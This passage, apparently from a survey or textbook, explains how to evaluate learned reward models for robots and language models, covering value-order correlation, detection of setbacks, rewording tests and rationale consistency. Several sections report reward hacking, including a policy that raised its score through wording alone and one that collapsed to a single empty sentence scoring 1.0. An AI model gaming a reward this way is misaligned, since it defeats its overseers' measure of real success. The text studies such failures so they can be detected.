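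## Whether the score moves in the right direction

Squared error measures how far scores are from the true values, but not whether they are too high or too low for a given state. A score can also rise while the robot is undoing its work, or fall while the robot is doing well.

### Too high or too low

Suppose a planner chooses between two states with true values of 0.6 and 0.5. If the learned function scores the worse state 0.2 too high, that state gets 0.7 and the planner picks it. If the function scores it 0.2 too low, it gets 0.3 and the planner still picks the better state. The squared error is 0.04 either way. For the better state, only scoring it 0.2 too low changes the choice.

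When there are many candidates, scores that are too high cause more mistakes than scores that are too low, because there is only one best state and many others that could be scored above it. With only two candidates, both errors are equally harmful. Suppose there are 20 other states worth 0.5 each, and every score independently has a 5% chance of being 0.2 too high and a 5% chance of being 0.2 too low. The chance that the best state's score is too low is 5%, but the chance that at least one of the other states' scores is too high is 64%. This supports the advice in *FOUNDER* to put precision before recall.

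Averaging signed errors separately for good and bad states keeps opposite errors from canceling out. A function that scores failures 0.2 too high and successes 0.2 too low can have an overall average error of zero. Many learned scores also have no unit in common with the true values, so their signed errors can't be computed. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* introduces *RRM-Bench-1K*, a benchmark that avoids this problem by measuring *false credit*, the share of failed runs whose final score is at least the median final score of completed runs of the same task.

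The benchmark measures false credit on 34 runs in which the robot made the motions of the task without any effect or competently did the wrong thing. The false-credit rate was 3% for Flora-Rewarder (the reward model from *FLORA*), 9% for Robometer, 50% for VLAC-Cut and 56% for TOPReward. With 34 runs, 3% is a single run, so the order of the best models means little. But a filter set at the median score of completed runs keeps about half of those runs by definition, and with TOPReward it would also keep slightly more than half of these failures.

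### Rising and falling

A function that scores every state 0.2 too high still gets every change in score right, but smaller errors can reverse a change. Suppose a robot has put half of the nuts on a plate, then bumps the plate and loses some, so that true progress drops from 0.5 to 0.4. A function that outputs 0.47 and then 0.48 is never off by more than 0.08, but it rewards the bump because its score rises when it should fall.

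Missing a setback does the most damage when training rewards the robot for changes in the score. Some reward models compare two frames and output the change directly. Suppose one of them gives +0.3 for lifting the cup and 0, instead of −0.3, for dropping it. A robot that lifts and drops the cup ten times then collects a reward of 3, while finishing the pour might be worth 1. With potential shaping, the robot would lose the reward for lifting the cup each time it dropped it.

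### Value-order correlation and the clock

Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) introduced value-order correlation (VOC) alongside their prompting method, GVL, in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*. VOC is the correlation between a video's scores and the order of its frames. They computed it as a rank correlation on 1,000 recordings from 50 robot data sets and on 250 further tasks for a two-armed robot.

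A score that outputs only the time since the video began ranks the frames in time order, so its VOC is 1.0 even on a video of an empty table.

Ma and colleagues found that when a vision-language model received frames in order, its progress estimates climbed steadily whatever the robot did, and VOC was distributed in much the same way for successful and failed runs. GVL therefore shuffles every frame except the first, which stays in place because many videos are just as plausible backwards. With shuffled frames, the two distributions separated. On six simulated tasks with a policy that succeeded about half the time, treating every video with a VOC above 0.5 as a success was right 71% of the time.

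Shuffling the frames doesn't help test a reward model that needs them in order, such as one that tracks what the robot has already done. VOC also can't distinguish a bad model from a bad video. Ma and colleagues treat low values as a sign of poor data, which is convincing for DROID, where the average was −0.01 and many low-scoring videos had poor camera angles. Their explanation for the average of −0.85 on RoboNet, that the robots move aimlessly, is less convincing, because aimless movement should give a correlation near 0, while −0.85 means that the model put the frames almost in reverse order.

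Part of the evidence for VOC as a measure on its own comes from a small robot experiment, in which Ma and colleagues used GVL's estimates to give more weight to the most productive moments in training data for seven real tasks. The weighting helped on four of the five tasks where VOC was above 0.4 and hurt on both tasks where it was below 0.2. With ten trials per task, the individual differences are uncertain, but the pattern is encouraging. Ma and colleagues also warn that VOC suits tasks whose frames have a single correct order, which wiping and stirring may not have.

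VOC on successful videos now barely separates the best models. *FLORA* tests models on robots and scenes outside the training data, where GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 both reached 0.997 and the lowest of ten general-purpose models reached 0.897. Flora-Rewarder reached 0.996, but that figure comes from a running total of its quality scores for each step. Those scores cannot be negative, so the total cannot fall, whatever the video shows.

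### When nine steps in ten go up

Testing on runs that include setbacks solves only part of the problem, because setbacks are rare. Suppose a test has 1,000 steps, and progress rises on 900 of them and falls on 100. A predictor that always predicts "rising" is right on 90% of the steps.

*Falling recall* is the share of real falls at which the score goes down. *Falling precision* is the share of predicted falls that are real. The *F1* score combines the two as $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, and *macro-F1* is the average of the F1 scores for rises and falls. For the always-rising predictor, the F1 for rises is $2 \times 0.9 \times 1/1.9 = 0.947$ and the F1 for falls is 0, so the macro-F1 is about 0.47.

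| Predictor | Accuracy | Falling precision | Falling recall | Falling F1 | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "rising" | 90% | – | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Always "falling" | 10% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| Catches 70 falls, with 150 false alarms | 82% | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

Only the last predictor is useful, even though it has lower accuracy than the first. Falling F1 also has a trivial baseline. Always answering "falling" gets 0.18, so a model with a falling F1 of 0.2 is only slightly better than that.

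### Real setbacks in RRM-Bench-1K

RRM-Bench-1K has 1,117 videos of five types of real robot attempting 52 tasks. The robots ran learned policies, so the failures are ones that such policies make. Many videos show the same run from another camera or pair it with a narrower instruction. The benchmark's progress label falls at least once in 122 runs, more than half of the total, so there are fewer than 250 separate runs.

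To make the labels, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* first lists the conditions that earn credit in each task, such as each book standing on its shelf. Annotators then mark the moments when a condition becomes true, when it stops being true and when an attempt fails. A program turns these marks into a score over time that goes down when the robot undoes its work. In one run, the robot had completed two of four steps in putting books back when it swept the shelf off the table, and the label dropped to zero. The survey plots nine models' scores for this run. Five fell to 0.05 or below, but two ended higher than they had been before the accident.

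Four sets of videos each separate real progress from something that usually accompanies it:

- *Action–Effect* has convincing movements that achieve nothing, such as wiping with an empty gripper.
- *Semantic/Ordered Constraint* has skilful actions that break the instruction, such as placing an object in the wrong basket.
- *Persistence/Reversal* has results that the robot achieves and then loses.
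- *Visibility* has camera views that hide the decisive moment.

The survey tests 27 evaluators: 19 specialised robot reward models, seven general vision-language models, and one decision model that returns probabilities over fixed answers. The main test compares scores one second apart. It covers 17,381 steps on which the label changes, and the label falls on 1,702 of them (9.8%). A score that stays the same counts as wrong.

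The survey queries the general models in two ways. In a "pair" query, the model receives two neighbouring frames and must choose between progress and regress. In a "sequence" query, it receives the whole video in order and must give a completion percentage for every frame. The first row of the table is a clock, which on this test is the same as always answering "rising".

| Evaluator | VOC | Accuracy | Falling precision | Falling recall | Falling F1 | Macro-F1 |
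| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clock | 1.000 | 0.902 | – | 0 | 0 | 0.474 |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 0.721 | 0.172 | 0.472 | 0.252 | 0.541 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, sequence | 0.898 | 0.563 | 0.736 | 0.244 | 0.366 | 0.553 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pair | – | 0.865 | 0.326 | 0.355 | 0.340 | 0.632 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.812 | 0.181 | 0.263 | 0.214 | 0.554 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.241 | 0.209 | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.241 |
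| VLAC-Cut | 0.695 | 0.853 | 0.276 | 0.268 | 0.272 | 0.596 |
| ProcVLM-2B | 0.382 | 0.533 | 0.128 | 0.465 | 0.201 | 0.441 |

No evaluator was as accurate as the clock baseline. VLAC-Cut, whose training videos include failures and recoveries, had an accuracy of 0.853 but missed 73% of the falls, and about 72% of the falls it predicted were false alarms. Its F1 score for falls was still the highest of any specialised single-camera model.

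RoboReward has a high VOC (0.807) but the lowest falling F1 of the specialised models (0.072). Because it gives only whole-number grades, its score rises in jumps. The score correlates well with time because it rises overall, but it stays flat on about three quarters of the steps. These flat steps also explain its very low accuracy, since the test counts each one as an error, even when the change was too small for a five-grade scale to register.

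VOC is a poor guide to how well specialised models detect falls. Among the 18 specialised models with both figures, the model with the higher VOC has the lower falling F1 in 52 of the 153 possible pairs. The rank correlation between VOC and falling F1 is 0.38 for these models, compared with 0.71 for the seven general models.

Most specialised models have the opposite problem to RoboReward's, with scores that fall too often. The median model's score falls on a quarter of the steps where the robot is making progress. There are more than 15,000 such steps, so this produces almost 4,000 false alarms, more than twice the number of real falls. The general models rarely make this error when given the whole video, but then they miss most of the real falls. For all seven, switching from pair to sequence queries made predicted falls more reliable but caught fewer of the real ones. A result for "GPT-6.1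 Sol" therefore means little unless the tester also reports the form of the query.

Some of the low recall comes from the labels. About half of the falls mark the end of a failed attempt, when the program withdrew credit it had granted during the attempt. A model that gave no credit for the attempt has none to withdraw, but the test still counts this as a missed fall.

The survey also reports that 17 of the 27 evaluators give scores that correlate more strongly with elapsed time than with the task state on most of the 131 runs in which the two diverge. The median difference between the two correlations was at most 0.05 for every evaluator, which weakens this evidence.

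### Some setbacks look like progress

Recall for one type of setback means little without a baseline. A model whose score falls at random on 40% of all steps will catch about 40% of drops and 40% of misplacements. The survey therefore compares a model's recall for each type of setback with the share of all steps on which its score falls.

Drops and failed releases cause 704 of the falls. Every general model caught these more often than its baseline, by 10 to 36 percentage points. Wrong placements cause 54 falls, and no general model beat its baseline on these by more than 4 points. In one run, the robot released a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full completion. Wrong placements are probably harder to catch because they look like success unless checked against the instruction, while a drop looks like an accident. Robometer did better on wrong placements,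 at 19 points above its baseline, but no specialised model caught more than half of them.

Models responded more clearly when the robot lost something it had already achieved. Robometer detected 55% of these falls, 40 points above its baseline. VLAC-Cut detected only 15%, although its overall falling F1 is better than Robometer's. But the 66 falls come from just seven runs, so one accident, such as the collapsing bookshelf, can shift the figures a lot.

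The models also did badly on clean successes, where almost every predicted fall is wrong. Penalising a robot for correct steps can be as unhelpful as ignoring its mistakes. Of the 26 evaluators with a single-camera score, 21 had a lower macro-F1 here than the always-rising predictor.

### When the camera cannot see the result

Annotators also marked whether each camera view contains enough evidence to judge the task. The survey compared 347 videos shot from poor views with videos of the same runs shot from better views, so only the camera changed. The poor view lowered macro-F1 for 24 of the 26 evaluators, by up to 0.129. In one successful run, the robot put a bottle opener in a drawer. Claude Opus 5.5's final score was 1.00 from the front camera and 0.04 from a wrist camera that faced the drawer front.

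Another 22 videos contain no evidence about the task. With pair queries, six of the seven general models still predicted progress on 55% to 99% of the steps. The survey concludes that no evaluator can signal that it lacks evidence. This is true of the evaluators as tested, but the pair prompt gave models no way to decline, since it required them to choose between progress and regress and to pick the better-supported one when in doubt. With sequence queries, the scores stayed almost flat. This is sensible when the video shows no evidence, but the test counts it as an error because the robot was making progress out of sight.

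More camera views can help. On 205 clips with three synchronised views, GPT-6.1 Sol's F1 for falling with pair queries rose from 0.348 with the main view to 0.514 with all three. A single camera may not clearly show some of the setbacks missed in the main test.

### Rewinds, repeats and recoveries

For *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) staged their test situations instead of waiting for policies to fail. Operators controlled two-armed robots through 15 simulated and 20 real tasks, sometimes making mistakes on purpose, and recorded 2,792 test trajectories.

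One test detects scores that only track elapsed time by playing a successful video forwards and then backwards as a single sequence. The score should rise in the first half and fall in the second. *Cycle-VOC* measures the score's correlation with the correct order in each half and averages the two. A score that only tracks elapsed time keeps rising throughout, so it gets +1 for the first half and −1 for the second, which averages to 0.

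Another test uses tasks in which the scene returns to how it looked before, such as swapping blocks. Two frames may look alike even though the robot is much further through the task in the second. *Memory-VOC* is ordinary VOC computed on these videos. A function that uses only the current frame scores poorly, but one that only tracks elapsed time again gets a perfect score, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. A high Memory-VOC is therefore informative only alongside a high Cycle-VOC.

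The table's last column gives the share of recovery tests each model passed. The models had no demonstration of the task. The clock's figures follow from the definitions.

| Model | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC | Recovery tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clock | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 32.5% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 26.5% |
| TOPReward-32B | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.91 | 16.0% |
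| Robometer-4B | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 24.8% |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 3.1% |
| RynnValue-4B | 0.73 | 0.82 | −0.24 | 23.2% |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.20 | 0.37 | −0.25 | 33.8% |

Of these models, TOPReward comes closest to simply raising its score as time passes. If it did about as well on the forward half as in the ordinary VOC test, its Cycle-VOC of 0.25 implies a correlation of about −0.43 on the reversed half, so its score mostly kept rising while the robot undid the task. Robometer, by contrast, tracks the rewind well but does poorly when a scene repeats. GPT-6.1 Sol and Flora-Rewarder do well on both tests. The prompt for GPT-6.1 Sol included instructions to keep credit for completed work and remove it for undone work, which probably helped.

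A rewound video is an imperfect substitute for a setback. A cup falling off a table looks nothing like a reversed video of someone placing it there. Robometer, whose training included rewound videos, gets 0.89 on Cycle-VOC, but on RRM-Bench-1K its score went down at only 26% of real falls. The two benchmarks use different robots and tasks, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that rewinds are easier to follow than real falls.

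For the recovery tests, Liu and colleagues recorded groups of trajectories that begin with the same mistake and then diverge. In the first version, the robot carries on without correcting the mistake. In the second it corrects it, and in the third it tries to and fails. A model passes only if its score moves in the right direction at every stage:

| What the robot does after the mistake | At the mistake | Afterwards | Once the outcome is visible |
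| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carries on | Falls | Does not rise | – |
| Recovers | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Tries to recover and fails | Falls | Rises | Falls |

If every stage were a coin flip, a model would pass a quarter of the first kind and an eighth of each of the others, or about 17% on average. The best model without a demonstration passed 34%, and one version of Robo-Dopamine passed 39% with a demonstration. LIV, an older model that compares a single frame with the instruction, had a VOC of only 0.08 but passed 24%, about as many as Robometer. A pass rate between 20% and 30% is therefore little evidence that a model can detect recovery.

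The results for single stages are more informative. GPT-6.1 Sol's score rose after 89% of successful recoveries but fell after only 48% of failed ones. For Flora-Rewarder, the figures were 89% and 42%. In training, either score could therefore reward a robot for working on a mistake without fixing it.

The recovery tests require a model to raise its score during an attempt that is going to fail, because the robot is doing something useful at that point. This requirement is open to dispute. A function that gives credit only for achieved results would keep its score flat and fail the test, but that is a fault only if the user wants to reward effort rather than results.

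Liu and colleagues also measured needless movement in the score on flawless demonstrations. They divide the net change in the score by the total of all its rises and falls, then multiply by the share of time in which the score changes at all. A score that ends 1 higher but falls by a total of 1.5 along the way gets at most 0.25. Flora-Rewarder had the best result without a demonstration, 0.25, while GPT-6.1 Sol had 0.19 despite a VOC of 0.99. A score can therefore have a nearly perfect correlation over a whole video and still make many small moves in the wrong direction.

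### Finding the moment of a mistake

For training, knowing when a run went wrong is more useful than knowing only that it did. Liu and colleagues take the start of a score's largest drop as the model's estimate of when the mistake began. Flora-Rewarder had the smallest average error, at 25% of the video's length, and most other models were off by 30% or more. If mistakes were equally likely at any time, always guessing the middle of the video would also be off by 25% on average. One cause of error is that a score can drop further at another time. In one run, RoboFAC's score dropped around the time of the real mistake, but it had dropped further earlier, when nothing was wrong.

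*DenseRewardBench*, from *FLORA*, tests this ability more directly. Annotators labelled moments in 40 recordings of two-armed robots as normal, suboptimal or failure. A failure is a serious mistake, such as an unsafe action or one that makes the task impossible. The test covers 4,861 time steps, of which 300 are failures. Models receive the video in 16-second windows and label each step. They can use later frames to recognise an earlier mistake, so the test doesn't measure whether they could detect one in time to stop the robot.

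Flora-Rewarder found 53.3% of the failure steps. The best of ten general-purpose models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, found 11.7%, and GPT-6 Astra found none. But GPT-6 Astra came close to Flora-Rewarder at separating normal steps from bad ones (suboptimal or failure), with an F1 of 0.448 against 0.477. It seems to detect many of the bad steps but label them as suboptimal. Flora-Rewarder was trained on labels of the same type, so some of its lead may come from having learned how these annotators use the word "failure".

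Flora-Rewarder also labels about 11% of normal steps as failures. That is around 430 false alarms, compared with 160 failures found, so at most 27% of its failure labels are correct. A person checking the flagged steps could tolerate this many false alarms, but a training algorithm that penalised every flagged step would mostly penalise normal behaviour.

### Uses that need only the final score

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* argues that picking the good runs out of a set of finished recordings doesn't require sensitivity to setbacks along the way, as long as the final scores put whole runs in the right order. When the survey kept the top tenth of runs by final score, all of Robometer's selections and 93% of RoboReward's were full successes, compared with 47% of a random selection. RoboReward is thus one of the best filters in the study, although it has the lowest falling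 F1 of the specialised models. VLAC-Cut has the highest falling F1 among the single-camera specialised models, but it gave half of the deceptive failures as much credit as a typical success.

According to the survey, a score has to be more faithful the more strongly a policy optimises it. A policy in training can seek out whatever the score overrates, whereas a filter only chooses among existing runs. In CriticHack, an experiment the survey cites, training on a fixed learned reward raised both the success rate and the number of times the robot handled the wrong object. A good final score is no use to a monitor meant to stop a robot, because the monitor has to detect setbacks as they happen.

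A filter that selects runs for other robots to copy can miss rough handling if it uses only the final score. RRM-Bench-1K's labels record which of the task's conditions hold, but not how roughly the robot achieved them. In Tian and colleagues' recording, the robot hit a bowl with the lid it was lifting. If such a run still ended with the lid in the right place, the filter could keep it.

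## Tests that change the input and watch the score

In recorded data, good and bad attempts usually differ in several ways at once. If a reward model gives a higher score to a video of nuts poured onto a plate than to one of nuts spilled, the cause may be the nuts on the plate or a camera angle that only the successful runs share. A tester can separate the two by changing one thing and scoring the input again. The score should stay the same after a change that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the instruction (*invariance*), and move in the right direction after one that should, such as taking the nuts off the plate (*sensitivity*).

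*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) gives a definition for pairs of answers. A change preserves meaning if it keeps the substance of both answers and people prefer the same one before and after. Let $r$ be the learned score, $w$ and $l$ the better and worse answer, and $\tilde w$ and $\tilde l$ their changed versions. The *flip rate* is the share of correctly ranked pairs that the change puts in the wrong order:

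$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\#\{r(w)>r(l)\ \text{and}\ r(\tilde w)<r(\tilde l)\}}{\#\{r(w)>r(l)\}}.$$

For meaningful changes, let $d$ be +1 if the change improves the item $x$ and −1 if it makes it worse. Over $n$ changes, the rate of correct response is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,d\,(r(\tilde x)-r(x))>\varepsilon\,\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a margin for random variation, since some language models grade the same answer differently each time.

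A tester needs to measure both how often the score flips when the instruction is reworded and how often it changes when the instruction asks for a different task. A robot reward model that ignores its instruction has a flip rate of zero under any rewording, but its score also stays the same when the instruction asks for a different task.

Many papers report the drop in accuracy instead of the flip rate. The drop leaves out flips that are offset by newly corrected pairs. Suppose a model ranks 90 of 100 pairs correctly, and a change reverses 15 of those and corrects 5 of the 10 errors. Accuracy falls by 10 points, but the flip rate is 15/90, or 17%.

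### Finding the rule inside a learned reward

Michaud and colleagues were among the first to inspect learned rewards in this way. They began with *saliency maps*, which mark the parts of an input that affect the output most. To make them, they computed the gradient of the reward with respect to each pixel, or blurred one region of the image at a time and measured how the reward changed. A researcher can use a map to guess what rule the network might be using, then test that guess with hand-made *counterfactual inputs*.

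This is how the researchers found the rule in the grid described earlier, where the learned function outputs 1 unless a goal block is visible. The true reward takes the goal's position from the picture before the move, but the map showed that the learned function responded mainly to the picture after it. They suspected that its output depended only on whether a goal was visible. When they deleted the goal, the output was close to 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they added a second goal, the output was close to 0 for a move that should have scored 1, and with many goals it was negative.

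In the Atari game Seaquest, the score display was the most salient region. The digits change in the same frame that the player earns a point, so the network could predict the reward from the digits alone. In Breakout, the display updates one step too late to help, and the network relied on the ball's position. Removing the display left the Breakout outputs unchanged but made the Seaquest outputs much noisier.

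Removing the display, the main cue for the learned Seaquest reward, did not clearly make that reward worse for training. A policy trained on it earned 712 points with the display and 540 without, which were 41% and 58% of what a policy trained on the true reward earned under the same conditions. The comparison is rough because even the policy trained on the true reward lost almost half its points without the display.

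The grid shows more clearly why a flaw can be harmless. With two goals present, the learned function gives about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly less than 0 for anything else. Both numbers are wrong, but reaching a goal is still the best option. A saliency map gives equal importance to all changes in output, but a change affects the policy only if a different behaviour now earns the highest total. Michaud and colleagues therefore call their method conservative, meaning it flags many irrelevant differences along with the major ones. They also warn that it can miss problems.

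### Rewording the inputs of language reward models

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) applies 28 transformations to the paired answers in RewardBench. Some follow a template, such as adding ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate ordinary noise, such as typos, paraphrases, or repeated translation into Spanish and back. The rest are specific to one subject, such as renaming the variables in a program. Added quotation marks may be bad style and justify a lower score, but they affect both answers equally, so the paper mainly checks whether the ranking of the two answers holds.

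One transformation exposed a fault in RewardBench itself. In its mathematics problems, the right answer is always in a box and the wrong one always follows an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%, so part of its original accuracy came from the formatting. But the model must also have used the content, because a function that looked only at the format would have got every swapped pair wrong.

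Eighteen of the 28 transformations also changed which model was the most accurate among the seven that output a score directly.

Wu and colleagues then trained their own reward models in three ways: with standard training, with paraphrased answers added as extra training examples, and with an added penalty, $\alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y))^2$, for scoring an answer $y$ to prompt $x$ differently from its paraphrase $\tilde y$. The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy more than the extra examples did. The table gives ranking accuracy before and after the transformations for standard training and for training with the penalty.

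| Type of prompt | Standard: original | Standard: transformed | With penalty: original | With penalty: transformed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty reduced the drop in accuracy for every type of prompt, even though most of the transformations were nothing like the paraphrases used in training. But a smaller drop doesn't always mean a better model. On safety prompts, the model with the penalty was less accurate before and after the transformations. A model that guessed at random would have no drop, so testers should also report accuracy after the transformations.

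In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) change only the preferred answer, for example by removing its formatting, and measure how much its score lead over the rejected answer changes. This can reveal a dependence on formatting before it is strong enough to flip a ranking. They recompute the measure during training and give less weight to pairs whose lead is unstable. On the hardest part of another benchmark, RM-Bench, this raised a small model's accuracy from 41% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

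### Changes that should move the score

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests sensitivity by changing the prompt. Each item has four answers in different styles and four prompts, each written to make a different answer the best one. One prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. A model that always ranks the four answers in the same order gets exactly 50% of the pairs right and picks the best answer 25% of the time. Always favoring long or formal answers therefore gives no advantage. The best of 24 models got 70% of the pairs right and picked the best answer 49% of the time.

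Zhou and Li also write each prompt in three wordings and report how often all three produce the same ranking. A model that ignored the prompt would score 100%, so this figure means little without the accuracy figures.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of change to *process reward models*, which score each step of a written solution. The table shows the average change in a whole solution's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two models with 7 billion parameters.

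| Change | Should the score fall? | Qwen | Skywork |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps rephrased | No | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Wording made longer | No | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Wording made shorter | No | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Numbers in the question changed | Yes | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | Yes | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question replaced with an unrelated one | Yes | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | Yes | −0.07 | −0.20 |

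Both models pass the invariance tests easily, but they often still give a high score to a solution that belongs to another question. It is less clear which model is worse at this, because the paper's main text describes Skywork as the one that reliably penalises unrelated questions, while the averages suggest the opposite. Some of the small drops in score may also be reasonable. One example adds the assumption that two numbers are greater than 20, which need not make the rest of the solution wrong.

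*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* found that removing the problem statement barely changed reward models' scores, while changing numbers or disrupting the reasoning changed them a lot. The scores seem to depend more on whether a solution is coherent than on whether it answers the question.

### Rewording a robot's instructions

In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) keep the robot's video fixed and reword the instruction. They use 2,390 real trajectories and 21,673 checked paraphrases, about nine per trajectory. Vision-language models often gave the same video quite different progress scores, and in some cases the new wording changed the model's judgment from failure to success. The scores varied more when the paraphrase was further from the original, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning reliably reduced the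 variation. Reward models trained on robot trajectories gave much more stable scores.

How much harm this does depends on how engineers use the score. If they train with one wording, and another would only raise every score by the same amount, the policy learns the same behaviour with either. Sensitivity to wording does harm when it changes which attempt ranks higher, when training mixes several wordings, or when a fixed threshold decides what counts as success.

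A model could also be stable because it pays little attention to the instruction. A test on cross-task pairs, described earlier, would reveal this.

### When the change itself is at fault

A flip counts against the scoring function only if the change preserved the meaning. In software engineering, metamorphic testing means changing an input and checking whether the new output relates to the old one as it should. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) ran 561,297 such tests on three language models and found that false alarms remain a major problem. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), the models failed 18% of the tests on average, but a misspelling or paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning, so some of those failures are due to faulty tests.

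Whether a change matters also depends on what the score is supposed to measure. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, point out that formatting may be irrelevant to a judge of factual faithfulness but relevant to a judge of professionalism. Extra detail should lower a score for concision, but it may raise one for coverage. In their system, a language model reads a judge's description and generates suitable tests. Other models then check that each test fits the judge's purpose, that the new text contains the intended change, and that the expected effect applies to that text.

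For faithfulness, these tests' ranking of 11 judge models had a correlation of 0.85 with the models' ranking on human-labelled data. The correlation was 0.10 for an older toolkit with a fixed list of changes. The 0.85 figure is based on only 11 judges, so the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.96.

A reward model's score should sometimes change when personal details change. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) cites evidence that reward models change their preferences when "I am a woman." precedes otherwise identical responses, but notes that some tasks require treating groups differently.

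### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some reward models are language models that write out their reasons before choosing between two answers. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compare those reasons with the ones people gave. They start from expert comparisons with written explanations, which GPT-5 splits into separate, specific points, and keep the comparisons with three to seven points. The model under test gives a verdict and five reasons. Another language model scores how well each reason matches each human point, from 0 to 1, and pairs them off so that nothing counts twice. *Rationale consistency* is the average share of the human points that the model recovers:

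$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{S_k}{H_k},$$

where $S_k$ is the total score of the best matching for comparison $k$ and $H_k$ is the number of human points.

In one comparison, a user asked for adverts of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. The expert preferred answer B, partly because answer A left out the game's name and broke the limit. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o3-mini, also chose B. o3 made three of the expert's four points, but the smaller o3-mini made none of them. It praised B's emoji and credited B for the heading "Under 100 Characters" without checking the length.

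Across 19 models, the highest rationale consistency was only about 0.4. Although o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, its consistency was almost 50% lower. The absolute figures are hard to interpret because two experts might also list different points, and when five reasons are matched against seven points, the score can't exceed 0.71. Differences between models are more informative, and they barely changed when the researchers used another model to do the matching.

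Training a judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. Consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. Rewarding the judge for matching reasons as well as the right verdict raised consistency to 0.37, which is unsurprising because consistency was part of the training objective. Language models trained with the two judges as reward models provide better evidence. On a creative-writing benchmark, the model trained with the second judge scored 69%, against 62% for the one trained with the verdict-only judge.

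A model may pick an answer first and justify it afterwards, and comparing written reasons can't rule this out. A controlled change to the input can help test for it. If a judge's stated reason for preferring B is that A omits the product's name, a tester can add the name to A and see whether the preference weakens.

### Would a policy ever produce such inputs?

The main objection to all these tests is that the altered inputs may be unlike anything a policy produces. For example, a sensible policy would not wrap its answers in twenty quotation marks, and errors on inputs that never occur do no harm.

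A policy produces only part of the input. Users write the prompts and instructions, and they make typos and phrase things in their own way. Testers can limit their changes to the policy's part to ones that could really happen. *GridWM-Judge* tests vision-language models as judges of an agent's success. It makes a small intervention in a simulated grid and uses a planner to generate a trajectory that is still physically consistent.

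There is also some evidence that fixing the flaws improves results. Wu and colleagues used their reward models to choose the best of 64 answers, and also trained a language model on answers chosen this way. Across these tests, the version with the paraphrase penalty won up to 59% of comparisons against the standard one. The judge was the same language model that had written the paraphrases, though, so human judgements would be more convincing.

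Tiwari and colleagues answer the objection most directly, by altering what a trained policy writes. They trained a small language model on competition mathematics to maximise its score from a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model. On new problems, the average score rose from 0.246 to 0.641, while accuracy on the training problems never passed 4%. Rephrasing the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the average score to 0.472. Wording accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

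Rephrasing had lowered the scores of ordinary solutions by only 0.02 on average. That figure is for the larger Skywork model, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap suggests the objection is partly right. The altered recordings were unlike what the policy went on to write, but they made the reward model look safer than it was. A tester who wants to avoid training could draw many answers from an existing policy, keep the highest-scoring ones, and rephrase those.

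Editing normal solutions does not reveal every failure. A policy trained on the Qwen process reward model ended up writing only one sentence, in which it announced that it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contained no mistakes, so it received a score of 1.0. Scoring one nearly empty answer would have revealed this failure, but rephrasing or corrupting real solutions would not have.

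## How a high average accuracy hides systematic misordering

Suppose the robot has to pour the nuts onto a white plate next to a blue one. A tester has 1,000 pairs of recordings, each with one success and one failure. In 50 pairs, the failure is a neat pour onto the blue plate. In the other 950, the robot spills the nuts or never lifts the cup. Two learned functions each rank 950 pairs correctly. "Noisy" makes 50 unrelated mistakes. "Plate-blind" gets exactly the 50 blue-plate pairs wrong, because it always scores pouring onto the blue plate above pouring onto the white one.

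Both functions are 95% accurate, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. But a robot trained on Noisy can't deliberately reproduce whatever odd detail made one spill score well, so success still earns the most over many attempts. A robot trained on Plate-blind can outscore a success every time by pouring onto the blue plate, so a policy that maximised this score would never use the white plate.

A trained network normally gives the same video the same score each time, so its errors are not strictly random. An error matters if the policy can learn to produce the feature that causes it.

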